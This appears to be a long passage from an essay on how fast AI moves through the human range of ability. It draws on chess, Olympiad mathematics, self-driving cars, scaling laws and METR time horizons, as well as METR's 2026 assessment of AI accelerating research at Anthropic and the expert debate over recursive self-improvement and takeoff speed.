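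Grace also gave a reason why a more humanlike AI might cross the human range faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while a rough calculation from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests that people would gain about 300 points from each doubling of the brain. A beginner rated 800 is 2,082 points below Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Closing that gap would take 35 to 69 doublings at the programs' rate and about seven at the brain's. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, that means 10 to 21 years at the programs' rate and about two at the brain's. The brain figure is little more than a guess, but it illustrates how two systems with the same growth in computing power could spend very different lengths of time in the human range.

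### Mathematics

In mathematics, the most recent case, AI crossed the human range much faster. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in 2025. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026).

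Olympiad problems have known solutions, and the contestants are teenagers, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system matches the best mathematicians. Much stronger evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

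AI took 28 months to get from silver-medal standard to this proof. It is harder to date when AI entered the human range, because people vary so much at mathematics. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collected human scores on the tests that researchers use for AI. On the hardest part of one test, a doctoral student in computer science scored 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, teams drawn from 40 outstanding undergraduates and specialists together solved 35% in four and a half hours with internet access. AI models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The Policy Lab estimates that models passed the average person on technical tests in December 2022. By that estimate,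 AI took just under four years to get from the average person's level to a proof that no mathematician had managed.

Learning from checkable errors probably explains much of this speed. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof learned from which attempts passed the check, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from which games it won under the rules of Go. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also written in Lean, at first in 17 million lines. When a step in such a proof fails, the model can detect this at once and try another without waiting for a referee.

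People also contributed a great deal. In 2024 they translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on one problem, far longer than contestants get. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People had also posed the problem, built Lean and written the mathematics that Claude learned from. So the proof shows that AI is better than the best people at finding proofs, at least with an expert to guide it. No proof checker can score the skill of deciding which questions are worth asking, and the proof is much weaker evidence about that skill.

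### Driving

Driving shows how slowly AI can cross the human range when errors are hard to check. Nearly any adult can learn to drive. Yet when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles along a course of about 150. In 2015, Grace still counted driving among the cases of gradual progress.

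AI has now passed the average human driver on one important measure, injury crashes. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer of these crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The human average includes tired and drunk drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful professional.

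Waymo's driverless cars also still fail in ways that few people would. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

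A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still make a mistake at a road closure, because closures make up very little of all driving. Their rarity also makes them hard to learn from. A proof checker can reject a million bad steps in an afternoon without harming anyone, but a car company can't let its cars drive into a million closures. It can simulate closures, but its engineers have to think of the right ones.

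When errors are rare, it also takes longer to measure whether a system has passed human level. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have two or three in 270 million miles. That is too few to show whether self-driving cars are much better than people at avoiding deaths. A driving system could therefore become better than people at avoiding deaths years before anyone could demonstrate it.

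### How ability grows with computing power

The tasks so far each have their own history. For general-purpose models, the main historical evidence is how their abilities grow with the resources that go into them. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's error from those resources. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, when the other resources keep pace, a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as

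$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. The formula is the same for a model that can barely write a sentence and one that can pass a law exam, and nothing in it corresponds to human level.

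However, predicting text is only part of what a model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that prediction error doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which happens later in training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

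The ECI comes closer to measuring what people mean by ability. It uses a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model $m$ a capability $c_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

where $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. By fitting all these numbers together, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't build in a trend with either.

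Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the index scores lie close to a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues used a slope of 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 15 points. On Globaia's chart of the index, the best score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, or about 14 points a year. With the same slope, 14 points a year corresponds to a ninefold annual increase in effective compute, close to the tenfold increase that Genewein and colleagues had estimated from hardware, spending and algorithms.

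Better algorithms seem to account for a large share of AI progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues used. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. If companies could no longer buy bigger computers, the length of a crossing would depend on how fast algorithms improved. At threefold a year, algorithms alone would take 6.3 years to produce a thousandfold gain, while at sixfold they would take 3.9. AI research could also speed up algorithmic progress, the larger source of gains, though Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for that research.

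Epoch AI, which maintains the index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warned that the measures showing faster progress mostly concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. More recently, AI's own work may also have sped up progress, a possibility that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines.

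### Time horizons

METR measures ability more concretely, using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applied this measure to over a hundred software tasks.

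The horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 (3.3-fold a year) and more recently about every four (eightfold a year). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the tests had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Not long afterwards, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was longer than the 30 hours taken by the longest task in the suite.

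METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

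Learning from errors within a task could explain part of the growth. Suppose an agent makes a mistake about once an hour, and any mistake it fails to repair ruins the task. If it repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, its 50% horizon in hours is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{1-c}$$

An agent that repairs none of its errors has a horizon of 42 minutes. Repairing 90% of them raises the horizon to 6.9 hours, and repairing 99% raises it to 69 hours. As $c$, the fraction of errors repaired, approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit. This is one reason why, as Todd notes, many people expect the growth to become faster than exponential.

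The published figures don't fit a constant error rate well, though. If the rate were constant, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, Todd gives a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, a ratio of 14. The model must fail some tasks for reasons other than their length. A commenter on Todd's essay similarly argued that a junior programmer who masters tasks of several weeks can't automatically run a project of several years.

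Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

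Horizons are much shorter when measured on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had calculated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 20 months, but Naam found that the gap was widening. This is a serious problem for extrapolating the chart to jobs, and a smaller one for the narrower finding that models keep getting better at well-defined software tasks.

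### Why a smooth trend can't date the crossing

None of these trends slows down as models pass people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made the clearest comparison by placing groups of people on the scale that underlies the ECI, as if they were AI models. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, a skilled person from another field in February 2024 and a specialist in May 2025. A straight-line projection has them reaching the top human performers in October 2027, just under five years after they passed the average person. The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came partway through this period, when a barrier at human level should have slowed progress.

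Training no longer relies on imitation alone, so there is little reason to expect a barrier at human level. More computing power and better algorithms improve a network in the same way whether it scores below or above humans.

A trend doesn't show how wide the human range is, though. On the lab's scale, the average person scores 0.55, the specialist 2.54 and the top performer 4.53, so an AI that matches a typical specialist still has half the range to cross. But the top figure rests on only two results, one from the best player on the GeoBench test and one from the Olympiad medallist. Raising or lowering that figure by one unit would shift the projected date for AI to reach the top of the range by more than a year.

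The choice of tests matters even more. The lab left out eight of 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI models. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the specialists, mostly because ordinary people had taken the easy tests and specialists had taken the hard ones. A commenter on the study also objected that the average person still has a job, and scoring above that person on technical questions doesn't show that a model could do that job.

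Time horizons can't be used to measure the width of the human range either. They measure tasks by how long an expert takes to complete them, so an ordinary programmer and the best one don't have separate positions on the scale. A model with a 40-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a person who can complete tasks of up to 40 hours but no longer.

### Which cases we remember

Chess and Go are famous examples of AI progress because AI won. A list of tasks where AI has crossed the human range, from beginner to the best people, leaves out the slow ones, where AI reached beginner level long ago but still falls short of the best people. Suppose AI reached beginner level at ten tasks in the same year, and crossing the human range takes 5 years for the first task, 10 for the second, and so on up to 50 for the tenth. After 30 years, AI will have completed six crossings, which took an average of 17.5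 years. The average for all ten is 27.5 years.

New benchmarks add to this bias. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years are mastered by AI models within months. It also reports that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to favour human experts. Researchers design such tests around the models available at the time, so a model may go from failing to excelling without covering much of the human range. The many competitive games in the record bias it in the other direction.

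Selection matters more because AI doesn't improve at everything together. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, AI models still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By then, AI had been better than the best human chess players for twenty years, but self-driving cars still drove into roadworks.

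An AI that improves faster at some tasks than at others has no single date on which it passes human level. We could start counting when it matches the median person at most mental tasks, as Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI suggests, and stop when it beats the best people at every mental task. The length of that period would depend mostly on the tasks where AI improves most slowly, so rapid progress in mathematics would hardly shorten it. Someone who cares mainly about AI research could count fewer tasks, but those would include choosing what to study, where a mistake may take years to show.

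## Observation inside AI companies: is AI speeding up AI research?

Premise 4 depends on AI research more than on any other task, and AI companies are the only places to observe AI taking part in that research at full scale. Until recently, nearly everything the public knew about AI's role came from the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic let an outside group begin examining its internal records.

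### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The group was METR, the evaluation organisation that measures time horizons. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

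To measure the speed, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with scores for unreleased models as well as public ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could put both kinds on one timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each model. METR published its results on 5 November:

| Analysis | Speed of improvement since October 2025, relative to before |
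|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year.

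The third row is the most worrying. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread among the test tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An index of ability has no natural unit, so someone has to decide whether going from 150 to 160 is as big a step as going from 140 to 150. If the scale exaggerates the later steps, steady progress will look like acceleration. If progress is only 1.1 times as fast as before, there is almost no acceleration to explain.

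METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make benchmark comparisons with those rivals misleading.

Unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in speed before or after it. Adding the newer internal models, which fit that account badly, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

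All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish, and its team was not unanimous.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now try far more ideas.

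METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. METR presents this as a guess. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

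If Anthropic's speed at improving its models doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help the company would still have worked 1.2 times as fast as before. If the speed rose only 1.3-fold, the same 80% share would equal about a quarter of the old speed. AI's contribution is the increase in speed multiplied by AI's share of it, and both are uncertain, so the contribution could be large or fairly modest.

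*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration and found no obvious ones for the next year. This is some evidence against models in which a shortage of computing power soon stops AI researchers from speeding up progress. But a bottleneck can stay hidden until the work around it gets faster. For example, if AI lets researchers program experiments five times as quickly, the queue for computers to run them on grows only afterwards.

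The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI might make them soon.

### What Anthropic kept back

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a list of what works would be valuable to a rival,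 but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. The 80% figure is the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free in its data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

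The assessment also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version, from August, described AI's effect on the company's research as significant but less than a doubling of its speed. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a factor just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

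The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. The estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 and are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a rule that depends on that difference is hard to apply.

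### Counting code

AI companies more often publish simpler measures, and the simplest is the amount of code. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from less than 10% before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

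Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers used to spend writing it, a standard economic model gives their total increase in output as

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

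Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa raises the 2.8-fold speedup in labour to the power of 0.55. By this rule, an eightfold increase in code speeds up research as a whole by a factor of $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8.

Even this estimate may be too high, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In an early METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, and the assumption that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of the increase in researchers' output falls to a factor of about two. People also ask AI for code that they would not otherwise have bothered to write. One of Kwa's examples is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. But AI probably helps with more than code, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on about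 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with his approach.

The amount of code may also have kept growing. Kwa calculates that, on a simple exponential trend, it would have passed ten times the old level by the end of June. The formula becomes less reliable as the increase gets larger, because the result depends more on how well extra code can replace other research work. For an eightfold increase, the formula gives 2.75 if code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.9 if it is a good one (an elasticity of 2). For a fortyfold increase, it would give 3.6 and 11.

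### Asking people and timing them

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence that their answers can be wrong comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought that AI had shortened their tasks by about 20%, but it had lengthened them by about 20%.

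We can learn little from that result about the tools of late 2026, which are far better, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the programmers' inexperience with AI. The result is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

METR ran a follow-up in late 2025, but developers had come to prefer AI so strongly that METR could no longer run a clean randomised trial. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she keeps the first kind out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will show no benefit. Recruiting people who will work without AI also gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

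METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

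Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and used different measures, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the survey answers may well be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

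Anthropic's surveys have had further weaknesses. METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation came from a later poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

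By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average speedup of about twelve times in informal emoji polls. METR gave these polls little weight.

### Measuring how much research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a direct measure of AI's share of the company's research and development. Anthropic first estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure for February was under 1%.

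The growth is striking, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may misjudge what counts as leading in the same ways Claude does. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose people do 100 projects a month and Claude starts another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude then leads 26% of the work, but people still do all 100 of their projects, and the extra 35 might be worth very little. If Claude instead takes over 26 of the original 100 projects and finishes them instantly, while people do the other 74 at their old speed, research goes only 1.35 times as fast.

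OpenAI's main figure is a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing power that it devotes to AI coding. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows that OpenAI now relies much more on AI coding, but computing power is an input to research, and the company could use a hundred times as much of it without getting a hundred times as much research.

Tests of particular research tasks are more informative. 智东西 describes an experiment from Anthropic's study in which AI agents worked on an AI safety problem, choosing hypotheses and running all the experiments themselves. The agents closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next with those people had made in real research, and Claude's were better 64% of the time. The first result shows that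 AI can do a complete piece of research when there is a score to improve, but choosing which problem deserves a score is a separate skill.

### From more code to better models

For premise 4, AI has to write more code, the code has to produce more research, the research has to produce better models, and the better models have to speed up research again. The measurements so far cover these links unevenly:

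| Link | Evidence from inside companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces more code | Anthropic's counts of code per engineer | Measured, but without allowing for quality |
| More code produces more research | Staff surveys and Kwa's model | Estimated |
| More research produces better algorithms | Anthropic's internal estimates | Redacted |
| Better algorithms produce better models | Faster growth in benchmark scores, with faster growth in training compute ruled out | Scores measured on checkable tasks; cause inferred |
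| Better models speed up research further | Rising use of AI and rising self-reports | Not measured |

Cotra works backwards along this chain from METR's result. A model's capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since $3 + 1$ is twice $1 + 1$. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

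Research labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by between four and nine. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

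Ten is close to the twelve that staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. The match may be a coincidence, because both numbers are very rough. If progress had sped up only 1.4 times, as METR found when it included all developers, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast. AI would then need to multiply labour by about three, before any allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find.

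### Naam's and Salvaggio's objections

The same chain also supports the sceptics' case, because large gains at the start become much smaller ones by the end. Code per engineer rose eightfold and staff felt they were working twelve times as fast, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Diminishing returns of this kind are central to Ramez Naam's case against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

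Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, partly answers this. Mowshowitz's point about unreleased models applies here, because anyone who relied on public models in September lacked the data that show the acceleration most clearly. But a doubling is far from a runaway, and METR did not measure the strength of the loop, so its assessment does not refute Naam's main claim. His estimate is more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figure for the loop fell short by a factor of about 1.7. Naam says that better data could change his mind, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

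In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) points out that companies train models on tasks with checkable answers and then measure progress with benchmarks made up of the same kind of task. Getting better at these tasks doesn't show that a model is getting better at the other things it would need to improve itself.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions without seeing the papers, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software but did very badly at the rest. They couldn't choose good hypotheses, didn't respond properly to feedback, and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares an AI system left to improve itself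 to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, and argues that many copies of one model don't supply the variety of ideas that research needs.

This is a strong objection to the claim that AI could already run the whole loop, but METR didn't claim that. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the questions and notice most of the dead ends, and AI can speed up research a good deal by doing the programming in between. Salvaggio's evidence matters more for how far research can accelerate, because if people have to supply the judgement, their share of the work limits the speed. That share may be shrinking, since Anthropic found that Claude often made better choices than the company's researchers, but the NeurIPS experiment suggests that it is still large for open-ended questions.

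### Why a doubled speed doesn't yet show a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic was hiring staff and adding computing power, so METR's result can't show whether the loop would sustain itself without more of either. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which by his rule raises total research input by a factor of $3^{0.45}$, or about 1.6, without any help from AI.

METR also compared only two periods, before and after October 2025, which isn't enough to tell whether the loop is getting stronger. Suppose a company's models gained 14 points on the index in one year and 28 in the next. In the third year they might gain 20 points if the benefit from AI fades, 28 if it holds steady, or 56 if the loop is getting stronger.

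Cotra makes a good argument that holding steady would itself be significant. If AI gave researchers a single boost and then stopped getting more useful, harder problems would gradually cancel it out. Jones's growth equation shows how quickly. Suppose algorithms were improving threefold a year, difficulty rises as in the earlier worked example ($\beta = 0.5$), and AI suddenly triples the speed of algorithmic progress. If people and computing power then grow only as before, the speed after $t$ years, relative to the old one, is

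$$\frac{1}{1-\frac{2}{3}\times 3^{-t/2}}$$

This falls from 3 to 1.6 after one year and 1.3 after two. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster speed. Cotra expects it to grow because each better model should help researchers more than the last, and warns that the acceleration could then compound very quickly.

Whether the speed-up compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop is an increase of almost twelve times over 16 index points in research as a whole, including experiments. Staff polls put AI's help at about twelve times too, but they covered only people's own work, so they don't show that the threshold has been met. If labour and computing power matter equally, Cotra's tenfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Spread over 16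 points, that is about 7% per point, less than half of the 15% needed. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 14% per point, almost enough. Anthropic's redactions include the estimates of algorithmic progress that could help to tell these cases apart.

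## Surveys and forecasts: how long experts expect human level to last

Outsiders can't see those estimates, so much of the debate relies on the judgement of people who follow AI closely. They disagree far more about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence, than about when AGI will arrive. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the range of opinion. Some expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months of taking over AI research. Others expect this to take a few years, because AI would also have to automate the physical industries it depends on. Many sceptics expect AI scientists to speed up research only modestly, or just to stop it from slowing down.

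Forecasts also depend on how people define AGI. Suppose two forecasters expect exactly the same events, including superintelligence in 2032. One uses "AGI" for a fairly capable system that arrives in 2027, and the other uses it for a much stronger system that arrives in 2031. The first reports a gap of five years between AGI and superintelligence, and the second reports one year. Cotra notes that people who forecast AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker system, which makes the takeoff they predict look slower.

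### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked what would happen after HLMI arrived. Between 281 and 299 people answered each question:

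| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |

The argument in the last row was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. So the typical researcher gave the argument about even odds of being right but didn't expect AI to be vastly better than people within two years.

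We can estimate the gap for someone who gave both median answers about AI becoming vastly better. If the yearly chance stays constant between year 2 and year 30, it becomes as likely as not that AI is vastly better after $t$ years, where

$$0.9\left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^{(t-2)/28} = 0.5$$

This gives about 22 years. HLMI is a late starting point, since by then machines already outperform human workers at everything. The 22 years cover the time from "better" to "vastly better" and leave out the time AI takes to get from an ordinary person's level to HLMI.

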